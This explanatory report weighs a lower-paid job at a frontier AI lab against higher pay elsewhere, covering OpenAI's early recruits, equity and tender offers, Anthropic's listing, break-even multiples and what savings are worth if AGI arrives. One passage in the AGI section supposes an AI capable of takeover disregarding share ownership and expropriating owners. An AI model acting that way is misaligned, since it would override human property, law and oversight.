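# Lower pay at a frontier AI lab or higher pay elsewhere: how expected AGI bears on an engineer's choice

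## The choice and the terms needed to discuss it

Engineers who can build or run large AI systems sometimes have to choose between a job offer from a company that develops the most advanced artificial intelligence and a better-paid offer from elsewhere, such as a trading firm. Most of the considerations are the same as in any job choice, including pay, colleagues, risk and interest in the work. But engineers making this choice also face the possibility that AI able to do nearly all intellectual work will arrive within years or decades. If it does, savings could be worth far more or far less than they are now. Shares in the company that built the AI could make their owner rich or become worthless. Work done before the AI arrives might matter more than anything the engineer does later, and some of it might do harm.

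### Terms

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general AI models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. But according to *Why AGI could be here soon*, a primer from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, many people would already call it AGI if software agents beat humans at coding and reasoning and finished multi-week projects on a computer. Two people who name different dates for AGI may therefore have different events in mind.

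Timelines are the probabilities a person assigns to AGI arriving in each of many future years. A single date leaves out most of this distribution. Someone who says "about ten years" might see a 40% chance in the next three years or almost none, and the two beliefs call for different plans. The primer's own distribution is lopsided, since it argues that either AGI will arrive within roughly five years or shortages of computing power and research staff will slow progress considerably.

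An equity grant is a promise of shares, or of options to buy shares, as part of an employee's pay. Vesting is the schedule by which the shares become the employee's own. On an even four-year schedule, someone who leaves after two years keeps half. An employee who owns shares in a private company may still be unable to sell them. In July, Fortune (2026) interviewed a former OpenAI researcher, Ho, whose shares in the company had vested but remained locked up.

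Capability work is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful or to bring them sooner. Safety work is work whose main purpose is to reduce the chance of severe harm from AI. Frontier labs employ people to do both. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team on controlling future AI systems, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken second place to products. Within weeks he joined Anthropic, and *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) described his new role as almost identical. Many jobs are harder to classify than Leike's. For example, an engineer who keeps the computing clusters running mostly speeds up capabilities, though safety researchers use the same clusters.

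Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if a person takes a job and what would have happened otherwise. Replaceability is the likelihood that someone else would have done the same work, and the higher it is, the smaller the counterfactual impact. In *My path to OpenAI*, Greg Brockman writes that he left the payments company Stripe, which he had helped grow from 4 to 250 people, primarily because he felt it would do well with or without him. He thought the AI lab he then helped found would come about only if somebody worked on it full time.

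Earning to give means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. Career capital is the skills, contacts, reputation and savings that make a person's later work more effective.

### OpenAI's first recruits

Researchers faced an early version of this choice when OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit with no shares of its own to offer. That summer, Sam Altman, who then ran the startup accelerator Y Combinator, had proposed to Elon Musk that the researchers receive a competitive salary and Y Combinator shares, so that their gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build". Greg Brockman's template letter that November offered $175,000 a year plus 0.25% of each batch of Y Combinator startups. Both proposals appear in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

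In his draft of OpenAI's launch announcement, Musk wrote that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer". The published version has "the work is difficult" there instead. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers for the whole team. OpenAI raised every founding salary by $100,000 the next day and asked each person to promise to ignore rival bids.

Three sources help show how much these people gave up. The emails record several competing figures. *AI researchers earning over $1m at non-profit organisations* (Metz, 2018) reports what OpenAI paid its best-known researchers in 2016, based on the tax filing that nonprofits must release. Ilya Sutskever's Google figure comes from his court testimony, reported in Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026).

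| Recruit | Pay or offer elsewhere | Pay at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Wojciech Zaremba | About $1.25 million a year at Facebook's AI lab (spoken offer, no letter) | $275,000 a year plus Y Combinator shares |
| John Schulman | $250,000 a year at DeepMind, perhaps $300,000 after bargaining | $275,000 a year plus Y Combinator shares |
| Ian Goodfellow | $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares a year at Google | Over $800,000 in 2016, starting in March, signing bonus included |
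| Ilya Sutskever | $6 million at Google | Over $1.9 million in 2016, signing bonus included |

Sutskever told Metz that he had turned down offers worth several times the one he accepted, and that others had done the same. The table supports this for him and Zaremba. Schulman seems to have given up little or no pay, and Goodfellow earned about as much in his first year at OpenAI as he had at Google, where he returned after 11 months. The pay Sutskever accepted was also about seven times the standard founding salary. Andrew Tulloch, who was earning $800,000 a year at Facebook, was close to accepting OpenAI's offer in February 2016 but worried about the size of the pay cut.

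The recruits got more than the mission in exchange for lower pay. Altman told Fortune (2015) that they would have access to data from Tesla, and that he would try to add data from Y Combinator's startups. The lab also promised open research and offered strong colleagues. The whole pay gap therefore shouldn't be treated as money these people gave up to do good.

Sutskever's decision to join OpenAI looks better in hindsight than it could have in 2015. He testified in May 2026 that his OpenAI shares were worth about $7 billion, but the nonprofit he joined had no shares, so he could hardly have factored in such a sum when he decided. He was also a founder of what became one of the most valuable startups in the world. His result is therefore poor evidence of what an ordinary engineer who joins a lab today should expect.

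Frontier labs no longer always pay less. In *Inside the Great AI Talent Auction*, Woo imagines a senior OpenAI researcher whose shares have risen in value on paper as the company's valuation grew from under $20 billion to $260 billion in four years. In this scenario, Mark Zuckerberg offers the researcher tens of millions of dollars to join Meta's struggling AI lab. The researcher must still choose between money and working nearer the frontier, but staying at OpenAI may also make them rich.

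Much of the argument over whether anyone should take these jobs comes from the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers, policy staff and donors who think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. It overlaps with effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. 80,000 Hours grew out of that movement and is named after the rough number of hours in a working life. The primer estimates that only a few thousand people work full time on the risks from AI. It calls employment at the frontier companies "a difficult question" on which people worried about these risks disagree. Some would avoid the companies absolutely, while others want people who share their concerns to work at even the most reckless ones.

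### Best for the engineer, best for the world, or merely permissible

People who argue about taking a frontier lab job often mix up three questions. The first is which offer is better for the engineer, counting money, security, interest and family. The second is which offer does the most good for everyone. The third is whether the lab job is morally permissible at all. An engineer who cares only about the first question can ignore much of the literature without making an error in reasoning.

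In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, the philosopher Michael Cholbi separates the second and third questions. He rejects what he calls the maximalist view, that a person must take whichever job does the most good overall. His example is Gina, a biochemist who can either do laboratory research she would enjoy or lobby for the approval of a drug that might prolong the lives of hundreds of premature babies a year. Cholbi thinks taking the lobbying job would be admirable but not obligatory, for two reasons. First, if Gina must take it, she must also take the next such job and the one after that, and her own interests would never count. Second, many of her classmates could do the lobbying equally well.

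The second of these reasons is weaker than it looks. A maximalist who counts counterfactual impact has already subtracted what Gina's classmates would have achieved, and may well still conclude that she should go to the laboratory, so the argument has to rest on the burden on Gina.

Cholbi replaces the maximalist view with a duty to do one's fair share of improving the world, meaning the part that would fall to a person if everybody did theirs. He concedes that nobody can calculate this share precisely, but he thinks it is larger for people with more professional opportunities, which would include anyone with the two offers described here. A person whose job does little for the world can make up the share through charity or volunteering, so someone could take a trading job and still fulfil the duty.

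Some jobs are impermissible whatever else the person does. Cholbi's list of them covers work that involves killing or severely injuring people, cheating them, violating their rights or causing them significant harm. Whether capability work at a frontier lab belongs on the list depends on how dangerous one thinks it is and how responsible one worker is for the result. The common defence that "someone else would do it anyway" is relevant to how much good or harm a person does, but much less relevant to whether the job is permissible. An accountant who keeps the Mafia's books does wrong even if a dozen others would have taken the post.

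### A sum of four parts

If both jobs are permissible, the comparison comes down to a sum. The value of a job is

V = P + W + D + C

where

- P is the personal value of the pay, meaning what the money does for the engineer's own life;
- W is the effect of the work on the world, which may be negative;
- D is the effect of whatever the engineer donates;
- C is the position the job leaves the engineer in, meaning the career capital available for later work.

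Only the difference between the two totals matters, so anything both jobs provide equally can be ignored. W and D should both be counterfactual, meaning they count only what the engineer adds beyond what another employee or donor would have done.

Some care is needed to avoid counting the same dollar twice. A dollar the engineer gives away moves from P to D. Savings count toward P for the comfort and security they bring, and toward C only for the later work they make possible, such as two unpaid years on a research project.

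The four terms are in different units. P is one person's welfare, while W could involve a very small change in the chance of something that affects everybody. To add them, the engineer has to decide how much weight to give other people's interests relative to their own, and no formula supplies that weight. A purely self-interested engineer sets it at zero and counts only P, the private benefits of C, and any satisfaction or guilt that W and D bring. Someone who accepts the maximalist view gives a stranger's welfare the same weight as their own, and W and D will usually far outweigh the other terms. Most people are somewhere in between, and two engineers can reasonably choose differently because they set this weight differently, even with identical offers and identical beliefs about AI.

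### The example engineer

Suppose an engineer has the two offers below. All the figures are hypothetical and before tax, and they assume no raises, bonuses or further share grants.

| | Frontier lab | Trading firm |
|---|---|---|
| Salary per year | $300,000 | $850,000 |
| Shares vesting per year, at today's price | $300,000 | None |
| Total per year | $600,000 | $850,000 |
| Total over four years | $2.4 million | $3.4 million |
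| Cash alone over four years | $1.2 million | $3.4 million |

The lab's grant is worth $1.2 million at today's price and vests evenly over four years. At that price, the lab offer is worth $1 million less over the four years. If the shares end up worthless, the gap grows to $2.2 million, and if they rise enough, it disappears. The assumed salary is modest for the industry's most sought-after people. In January, Fortune (2026) described reported cash packages in the high six and seven figures at Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. An engineer with an offer like that may not face a pay cut.

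This report leaves open whether the lab job is capability work or safety work, because the salary could be the same for both. The choice between them changes W a great deal but hardly changes P.

The engineer's timelines, also assumed, are a 30% chance of AGI within 4 years, 40% in 5 to 15 years, and 30% later or never. The value of each job is then an average over three futures:

V = 0.3 × V(within 4 years) + 0.4 × V(5 to 15 years) + 0.3 × V(later or never)

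If the middle 40% is spread evenly, the engineer's median date for AGI is about ten years away. Planning only for that date would ignore the 30% chance at each end. The early band covers the same years as the vesting schedule, so this engineer sees a 30% chance that AGI arrives before all the shares vest.

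## What the two jobs pay, and when lab shares become money

The example assumes that the lab offers the engineer $1 million less over four years, but a real lab offer can be higher or lower than the alternative. A lab usually pays less guaranteed cash than the best trading firms and far more than a government institute or a nonprofit. Whether it pays more than another large technology company often depends on what the lab's shares turn out to be worth.

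### Who pays more

Published salaries cover only part of total pay. Business Insider collected US visa applications from early 2025, in which technical staff averaged about $292,000 a year at OpenAI and $387,500 at Anthropic, though the samples were only 29 and 14 people. That year xAI advertised many engineering jobs at $180,000 to $440,000, and Google, which owns DeepMind, advertised senior software engineering jobs at $166,000 to $244,000 plus a bonus and shares. Jane Street, a trading firm, listed base salaries of around $300,000 for quantitative researchers in New York. All of these figures have probably risen since.

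So labs and trading firms paid similar base salaries. Most of the difference is between the trading firm's yearly cash bonus and the lab's shares. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, advertised technical jobs in 2025 at £65,000 to £145,000, with no shares. Safety nonprofits have no shares to offer either, and they usually pay less than labs. For an engineer choosing between a lab and one of these employers, the lab is the better-paid offer, which is the reverse of the example.

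At labs whose value has risen quickly, shares can be worth several times an employee's salary. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's share-based pay for 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee. Anthropic's staff costs exceed $100,000 per person per month, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). Staff costs normally include benefits, payroll taxes and the accounting charge for shares, so this figure does not imply a typical salary of $1.2 million. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that the charge for shares was $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Divided among the 5,300 people Anthropic employed in September, that is about $69,000 per person per month, so shares probably account for most of Hale's figure.

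Both averages include executives and early staff with huge grants, so neither is a good guide to what a new engineer will get. But the example's $300,000 a year in shares looks modest next to them.

### Meta's offers in 2025

The largest known offers of 2025 came from Meta, which was also building frontier models. It had fallen behind its rivals and tried to hire their researchers. In June, Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million and that none of his best people had accepted. Several OpenAI researchers moved to Meta that summer, but one of them, Lucas Beyer, denied getting such a bonus.

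Some people refused offers and later changed their minds. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and then accepted roughly twice that. Andrew Tulloch, who had hesitated over OpenAI's offer in 2016, had co-founded the startup Thinking Machines Lab by 2025. According to the Wall Street Journal, he refused a Meta package that could have reached $1.5 billion over six years if everything went well. Meta disputed that description, and Tulloch joined Meta in October 2025.

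People who turned down Meta's offers for good may not have given up any money. Anthropic was valued at $61.5 billion in its March 2025 funding round and at about 24 times that when it listed on the stock market in November 2026. The gain per share was smaller because the company issued new shares in between, but an Anthropic employee who held $5 million of shares in mid-2025 may still have had something like $100 million at the listing. The employee couldn't have known this in 2025, but could reasonably have thought the shares might do well. Refusing Meta's money is therefore weak evidence of how much pay someone would give up for a mission.

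### From a grant to cash

Suppose the lab's shares are worth $100 each when the example engineer signs. The $1.2 million grant then comes to 12,000 shares. The number of shares is fixed from that day, but their value in dollars rises and falls with the share price.

The engineer's shares vest at 3,000 a year. Many startups add a one-year "cliff", so anyone who leaves within twelve months gets no shares. To turn vested shares into money, the engineer still needs the company's permission to sell and a buyer, and may owe tax before getting either.

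Some grants are options, which give the holder the right to buy shares at a fixed exercise price. US companies normally set that price at the estimated value of an ordinary share on the grant date, so the holder gains only if the value rises. Expansión's *La salida a bolsa de Anthropic generará nuevos multimillonarios* (2026) lists four steps for Anthropic's option holders to turn a grant into money: vest, wait for the company's limits on selling to lapse, pay the exercise price, and sell.

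A restricted stock unit, or RSU, is a promise to give an employee a whole share once the employee meets certain conditions. An RSU keeps some value even if the share price falls. At private companies, the conditions often include a stock market listing as well as years of service. Anthropic's RSUs follow this pattern, and NDTV Profit notes that most require four years of service. At companies whose shares already trade publicly, such as Google and Meta, an RSU becomes a share on its vesting date, and the employee can usually sell it within weeks.

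The US also taxes RSUs and options differently. It taxes an RSU as ordinary income, like salary, when the employee receives the share. It taxes many options when the employee exercises them, on the difference between the share's value and the exercise price. Someone who exercises options in a private company can therefore owe tax on shares they cannot yet sell.

The table compares 12,000 RSUs with 12,000 options at an exercise price of $100, before tax.

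| Share price at sale | Value of the RSUs | Gain on the options |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $600,000 | $0 |
| $100 | $1.2 million | $0 |
| $200 | $2.4 million | $1.2 million |
| $300 | $3.6 million | $2.4 million |

Companies usually compensate by granting more options than they would RSUs. An engineer comparing offers still needs to know the number of shares, the exercise price and the company's total share count, because the same dollar figure could describe very different grants. The example assumes RSUs.

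### Selling before a listing

Employees of a private company mostly have to wait to sell their shares until it organises a sale, called a tender offer. In October 2025, OpenAI let current and former employees sell about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. Each person could sell up to $30 million, a cap too high to affect someone with a grant like the example engineer's.

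Anthropic's terms earlier that year were much tighter. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, the company offered to buy shares only from people with at least two years' service, and would buy up to 20% of each person's shares, to a maximum of $2 million. On those terms, the example engineer could have sold nothing in the first two years. If the 20% applied to vested shares, they could then have sold 1,200 of their 6,000 vested shares for $120,000, assuming the price was still $100.

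Anthropic held a bigger tender offer in April 2026. Shareholders, including current and former employees, sold about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, for $4.66 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Seven months later the company listed at more than three times that price. Selling in April could still have been sensible, because somebody whose salary and savings both depend on one company has good reason to turn some of the shares into cash.

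### What the Anthropic listing allowed

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Mint reports that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, so a holding lost 13% of its opening value by the end of the day.

The listing gave employees' shares a market price, but employees couldn't sell them all at once. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, and they can sell up to another 35% after Anthropic publishes its 2026 results. An employee with 10,000 eligible shares could have sold 1,000 immediately, for $83,000 at the listing price, but would have to wait until early 2027 to sell the next 3,500 at the price then. Financial Express reports from the prospectus that more shares become available for sale in stages through 2027, with the last release due within 365 days of the prospectus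 date. The founders must wait longer than other staff.

Most employees will also be unable to choose freely when to sell. After the first two windows, they must use a 10b5-1 plan, a written commitment to sell a given number of shares at a set price and date. Mint reports that US regulators require at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and that Anthropic is extending this to 60 days for many staff. Employees can make a plan only during a five-day window around quarterly results, so someone who wants cash for a house or reads bad news about the company can't sell the next morning. Companies more often reserve these plans for senior executives. At Anthropic, they reduce the risk of insider trading, which allows managers to share more financial information with staff.

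Other insiders will be selling too. The public offering was 980 million shares, but the prospectus lists up to 1.7 billion that could become eligible for sale just after the annual results. It warns that these sales, or the expectation of them, could lower the share price.

Employees will also receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters but no economic rights, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so a job candidate should count them as worth nothing in dollars. The filing also describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, which the law requires to weigh the public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects alongside its shareholders' financial interests. Its directors could therefore lawfully make a choice that lowers the share price.

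### How many employees became rich

Much of the coverage used a figure of $44 million per employee, which NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* explains. At the end of September, Anthropic had 1.77 billion shares tied to options and 1.03 billion tied to RSUs. At $83 a share, these were worth $232.5 billion, and dividing that by 5,300 employees gives the average.

This figure doesn't subtract what option holders must pay to exercise. It also includes the RSUs, none of which had met their service condition by the day of the listing, but leaves out any shares that employees already owned outright. The filing's figure for options is more useful because it separates what people had earned from what they might earn by staying. At the end of September, option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which $73 billion had vested. That comes to less than $14 million per current employee,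 and some of it belongs to people who have left.

Hill, which runs a marketplace for private-company shares, and Sacra, which researches private companies, each estimated how the money was distributed. VCCircle's *Anthropic’s record $81-bn IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, which carries a Reuters report, says that both built models from public information, taking account of vesting, earlier tender offers, the timing of grants and how long staff stay. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) repeats a third estimate, which CNBC produced from Anthropic's filings.

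| Estimate | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hill | Equity held by employees other than founders after the listing | About 5,100 people above $1 million, 2,800 above $10 million and 598 at or above $100 million |
| Sacra | Vested equity of current and former employees, before tax, with the company worth $1.35 trillion | About 2,800 people with at least $1 million |
| CNBC | Paper wealth of early hires at $83 a share | At least 400 people with $100 million or more |

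Hill's estimate of 5,100 millionaires and Sacra's of 2,800 differ partly because Hill seems to count whole holdings, while Sacra counts only vested shares, at a lower valuation. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports the investor Paul Kedrosky's estimate that the median employee had been at Anthropic for only about nine months. If he is right, around 2,650 people had been there for less time than that, and most of them would own few vested shares or none. That would roughly fit Sacra's number, which is the better guide to money people could claim. Reuters could not verify either model, and the filing doesn't show what any individual holds.

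### Why early gains don't carry over to a new hire

Anthropic's stock options outstanding at the end of 2023 had an average exercise price of $0.52, and those it granted in 2024 averaged $1.30, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports. The listing price was about 160 times the first figure and 64 times the second.

Mediafax calculates that 10,000 options with an exercise price of $0.52 would gain about $825,000 before tax at the listing price of $83. With an exercise price of $1.30, the gain would be $817,000. The same number of options with an exercise price of $83 would have gained nothing at the listing price and about $142,000 at the first day's close. Early staff also tended to get more shares, because a grant of a given dollar value buys many more shares at $1 than at $83.

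An early junior employee could end up richer than a senior one who joined later. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised a job managing executives' calendars and expenses at $140,000 to $190,000 a year, with equity as "a major component" of the pay. The size of the grant isn't public, but 20,000 options at that year's average price would have been worth more than $1.6 million before tax at the listing.

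For someone joining at $83 to see a 64-fold rise, Anthropic would have to be worth about $96 trillion. A 160-fold rise would require a value of about $240 trillion. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the world's total output last year at $118 trillion, roughly half that. A company's value and a year's output are different kinds of quantity, and AGI could make the world economy much larger, but what happened to people who joined in 2023 is still not a good reason to accept a job today.

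The early employees also took a risk. Anthropic had $41 million of revenue in 2023 and could have failed. People who accepted low salaries at AI startups that did fail don't appear in stories about new millionaires.

Later hires could still do well. A grant priced at the April 2026 tender price had more than tripled in value on paper by November. But shares in other recently listed companies have gained much less. SpaceX listed in June at $135 a share and traded at about $141 later in the summer, while the chip company Cerebras traded at about $187 against a listing price of $185, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX*.

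Sacra's head of research, Ballve, told Reuters that growing companies tend to cut upfront share grants and raise salaries. He expects Anthropic to keep large grants mainly for the people it most wants to hire. An offer from a listed lab may therefore include more cash but be less likely to make an engineer rich than an offer from 2024.

### The break-even multiple

Over four years, the example engineer is comparing $3.4 million in cash with $1.2 million in cash and $1.2 million in shares. If the shares are worth m times as much when the engineer sells them, the two offers are equal when

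1.2 + 1.2 × m = 3.4

so m = 2.2 / 1.2, or about 1.83. This is the break-even multiple. For any pair of offers it equals the cash gap divided by the value of the grant at hiring. With 12,000 options at an exercise price of $100 instead of RSUs, the price itself would have to reach 2.83 times its starting level, because the engineer wouldn't get the first $100 of each share.

The price growth needed to reach 1.83 depends on when the engineer sells. If they hold everything and sell after four years, the share price has to grow by about 16% a year. If they sell each batch as it vests, at the end of each year, it has to grow by about 26% a year, because the early batches have less time to rise. Holding also raises the break-even multiple, because the trading firm's extra pay arrives as cash that the engineer could invest in the meantime. If they invested the extra $550,000 a year at an assumed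 7%, they would have about $2.44 million by the end of the fourth year, and the break-even multiple for shares sold on that date would be about 2.03.

The company has to grow by more than the share price does. A share's price is the company's value divided by the number of shares, and companies keep issuing new ones to staff and investors. This is called dilution. The required company value is

today's value × 1.83 × growth in the number of shares

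For a grant priced at Anthropic's listing, the share price would have to reach about $152. At that price, the company would be worth $2.75 trillion if it issued no new shares, or $3.3 trillion if the number of shares grew by an assumed 20% over four years. The second figure is a little under two-thirds of Apple's $5.12 trillion value at the time of the listing. Anthropic's plans already allow for some dilution, since the board may add up to 2% to the holdings of a subsidiary the company set up for public benefit each time the share price rises by another 50%.

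The multiple doesn't measure how likely the shares are to reach it, and shares with a good average outcome can still be very risky. Suppose the engineer sees a 50% chance that the shares become worthless and a 50% chance that they quadruple. The average multiple is 2, so the lab pays $3.6 million on average, more than the trading firm. But half the time the engineer ends up with only the cash, so a person with children and a mortgage could reasonably take the trading job. The shares may also do best if AGI arrives, which affects their value to the engineer in a way this average doesn't capture.

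The trading firm's pay may be less certain than the example assumes. If the $850,000 were a $300,000 salary plus a $550,000 bonus, and the bonus came in at half that level each year, the firm would pay $2.3 million over four years. The break-even multiple would drop to about 0.92, so the lab offer would pay more even if its shares lost a little value. An engineer with a real offer would benefit from finding out how much of the trading firm's figure is guaranteed by contract before worrying about the lab's valuation.

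If the engineer receives RSUs and sells them as they arrive, tax changes the comparison less than one might expect, because both salary and RSUs then count as ordinary income in the US. Options, or shares the engineer holds for longer, need a separate calculation.

### How much pay people give up for work they value

All of this assumes that the engineer likes the two jobs equally. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern tested whether people accept less money for work they prefer. He studied biologists finishing postdoctoral posts, many of whom had several job offers at once. Only some of the employers let their scientists publish research.

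Stern compared the offers that the same scientist had received and found that the jobs that allowed more science paid roughly a fifth to a quarter less. Comparing different people's salaries would have been misleading, because the best scientists tend to get offers with both high pay and freedom to publish. Similarly, high average pay at AI labs doesn't prove that the staff gave nothing up, since many of them could have had very high pay elsewhere.

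In the example, the lab offer is 29% lower than the trading offer at today's share price. If the engineer would happily give up a fifth to a quarter of the trading pay for the more interesting job, the lab package needs to be worth only $2.55 million to $2.72 million, and the break-even multiple falls to between 1.13 and 1.27. The engineer would be wrong to use Stern's figures this way without considering their own tastes. His sample was small and covered one field in the 1990s, and none of those biologists was giving up a million dollars. His estimate also describes the pay gap between offers, which could be more or less than a particular scientist would have been willing to give up.

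Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach asked science and engineering PhD students in a survey how much pay they would want from jobs with and without freedom to publish (*Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists*, 2014). The answers differed widely, and some students put little or no price on the freedom to publish.

Later experiments tested whether people care about an employer's good works. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a real data-entry business and randomly varied its job advertisements. Mentioning the social purpose of the work raised the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as raising the wage by 36% did. In Vanessa Burbano's 2016 experiments on online job marketplaces, workers asked for less pay after learning about an employer's social responsibility.

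Random assignment makes it fairly clear that the message caused the difference in these experiments. But the jobs were short and low-paid, and applying for one takes very little effort. A data-entry worker applying because the employer helps children does not show that an engineer would give up $1 million for a mission. The results are better evidence that an attractive mission lets an employer recruit for less money, which gives the engineer reason to check how much lower a lab's cash offer is because of its mission.

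The engineer can get a more personal estimate by imagining the trading firm cutting its offer in steps, from $3.4 million to $3 million, then $2.6 million, and noting where they would switch to the lab even if its shares never rose. If they would switch at $2.8 million, the lab's work is worth $400,000 to them over four years, and the break-even multiple is 1.5. That $400,000 should cover only how interesting the work is, the colleagues and the status, because the work's effect on other people is counted in W.

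## What savings and lab shares are worth if AGI arrives

The break-even multiple assumes that a dollar is equally useful however the next few years turn out. If AGI arrives, that assumption could be badly wrong in either direction. Savings would be useless if AGI killed the engineer, and nearly useless if it gave them everything they wanted. But if AI does the work that now earns a salary, savings could be all the engineer has to live on.

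### Four outcomes

By the end of a four-year job, the example engineer could be in any of these situations:

- **Catastrophe.** AGI kills everyone, or leaves people unable to use what they own.
- **Shared abundance.** AGI makes almost everybody rich, through cheap goods, public payments or both.
- **An owners' economy.** AGI does most paid work, wages collapse, and people live mainly on what they own.
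- **No AGI yet.** Jobs and money work much as they do now.

*Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) calls the extreme versions of catastrophe and abundance "doom" and "bliss". In its model, the two affect asset prices identically because more money wouldn't make anyone better off in either.

The worth of a saved dollar is then a sum over the four outcomes:

worth = sum of (probability × return × usefulness)

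The return is what the dollar has grown or shrunk to. Usefulness is how much good one more dollar does the engineer then, compared with today.

Economists usually assume that an extra dollar is worth less to people who spend more. In a simple version, someone who can spend five times as much benefits a fifth as much from another dollar, and someone who can spend only a third as much benefits three times as much. The example therefore values an extra dollar at 0.2 under shared abundance and 3 in the owners' economy. A steeper assumption, also common, squares these values, giving 0.04 and 9. The choice of assumption matters a lot in such calculations. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which weighs faster growth against the risk of extinction, reports results that are "extremely sensitive" to the assumed aversion to risk.

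### Why capital might matter more

L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, argues that money will probably still matter after AGI, contrary to what people who expect AGI sometimes say. He starts from how hard it is to turn money into good work today. The best people are rare, outsiders struggle to identify them, and many won't work for whoever pays most. Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, started two years before SpaceX and had much more funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX is far ahead.

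AI workers would remove these obstacles, since anyone who could afford the computing power could run copies of the best one. Money would buy results more reliably than it does now, and people without money would have no valuable labour to sell.

L Rudolf L also doubts that governments would reduce inequality. States have educated and looked after their people partly because they needed productive workers, and AI would weaken that reason. He adds that large reductions in inequality have historically followed wars, revolutions, state collapses and pandemics, and almost never a deliberate political choice. Christiano had earlier argued in *Machine intelligence and capital* that the distribution of wealth soon after human-level AI arrives could last a very long time, because whoever controls today's resources tends to control what those resources produce.

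Wages have made up roughly 60% of all income for centuries, according to *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), a conversation with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell. The rest goes to owners of land, buildings, machines and companies. Suppose AGI doubled total income and cut the wage share to 10%. For every $100 of income today, there would be $200. Workers would get $20 of that instead of $60, and owners would get $180 instead of $40. But the wage share has not collapsed during all the automation since the Industrial Revolution, so there is little historical support for a fall this large.

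L Rudolf L later added a note to his essay because many readers had taken it as advice to save. His main concern was that institutions would stop needing people. An engineer with $2 million could still pay the rent, but would have no more influence over those institutions than one with no savings.

### Why savings might not help

The argument no longer applies if humanity goes extinct or if a government shares the gains widely. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* disputes a scenario in which a few people buy up other people's claims to resources in space. In that scenario, the wealthy end up in control only because the claims can be traded for assets on Earth, and lawmakers could forbid such trades. L Rudolf L would reply that lawmakers may no longer have a reason to forbid them. If he's wrong, everyone shares in the abundance, not just the owners, and the engineer's savings add little.

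AGI could also make most goods cheap. Each dollar of savings would then buy more, but the engineer would need fewer dollars. Prices would fall least for things that AI can't make more of, such as land in a popular city. San Francisco housing is already a small-scale example. AI companies have made many people there richer without adding many homes, and the median house price has reached $1.7 million, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco's AI boom is pricing out six-figure tech workers*. In Michigan Public's *AI wealth is creating a 'mansion shortage'* (2026), a home-hunter with a new job in investment banking says he arrived at a viewing two minutes after it opened and found ten people there.

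Expropriation is a more serious problem for someone relying on lab shares. *On owning galaxies*, a post about people who expect their OpenAI shares to buy them galaxies, argues that property rights last only as long as somebody powerful enforces them. The Aztecs lost their gold to the Spanish, who had better weapons. An AI much more capable than any human would have even less reason to respect share ownership. The post adds that even an AI that cared about humanity might not preserve existing shareholdings, since the distribution of wealth when it arrived would be arbitrary.

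Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, disagreed in the comments. He thinks a successful AI would probably follow its company's written rules, which require it to obey the law and serve its users. Governments and companies would then carry on, and money could keep its value because nobody would have had time to replace it. Others in the discussion doubted that training on such rules would keep working in an AI that could take over.

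Owners can also lose property without violence. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* describes a hypothetical in which some nobles make the kingdom's laws and finances so complicated that the others lose their wealth through due process. A small shareholder in a lab could lose out in a similar way if the lab's directors or a government rewrote the terms of the shares.

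These replies reduce the probability of an owners' economy in which the engineer keeps their own assets, the only version in which those assets should be rated highly useful. The probability stays above zero because none of the replies shows that redistribution or expropriation is certain.

### The "permanent underclass"

Some technology workers already worry about falling into a "permanent underclass", their name for people who don't own enough when their labour loses its value and can never catch up afterwards. In a New York Times essay that also appeared on RealClearMarkets as *Silicon Valley Is Bracing for a Permanent Underclass* (2026), Jasmine Sun writes that most people she knows in the AI industry think the median person is "screwed".

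People with very high pay have this fear too. Moneywise's *Viral social media post sparks debate* covers an argument over whether $500,000 a year in San Francisco is enough to escape. In the post, venture capitalist Deedy Das described a new elite of about 10,000 people in AI with more than $20 million each. According to The American Bazaar, he also described professionals trying to move to AI startups, found companies, or get jobs that pay in shares. These are one investor's observations, and nobody seems to have counted how many people changed jobs for this reason.

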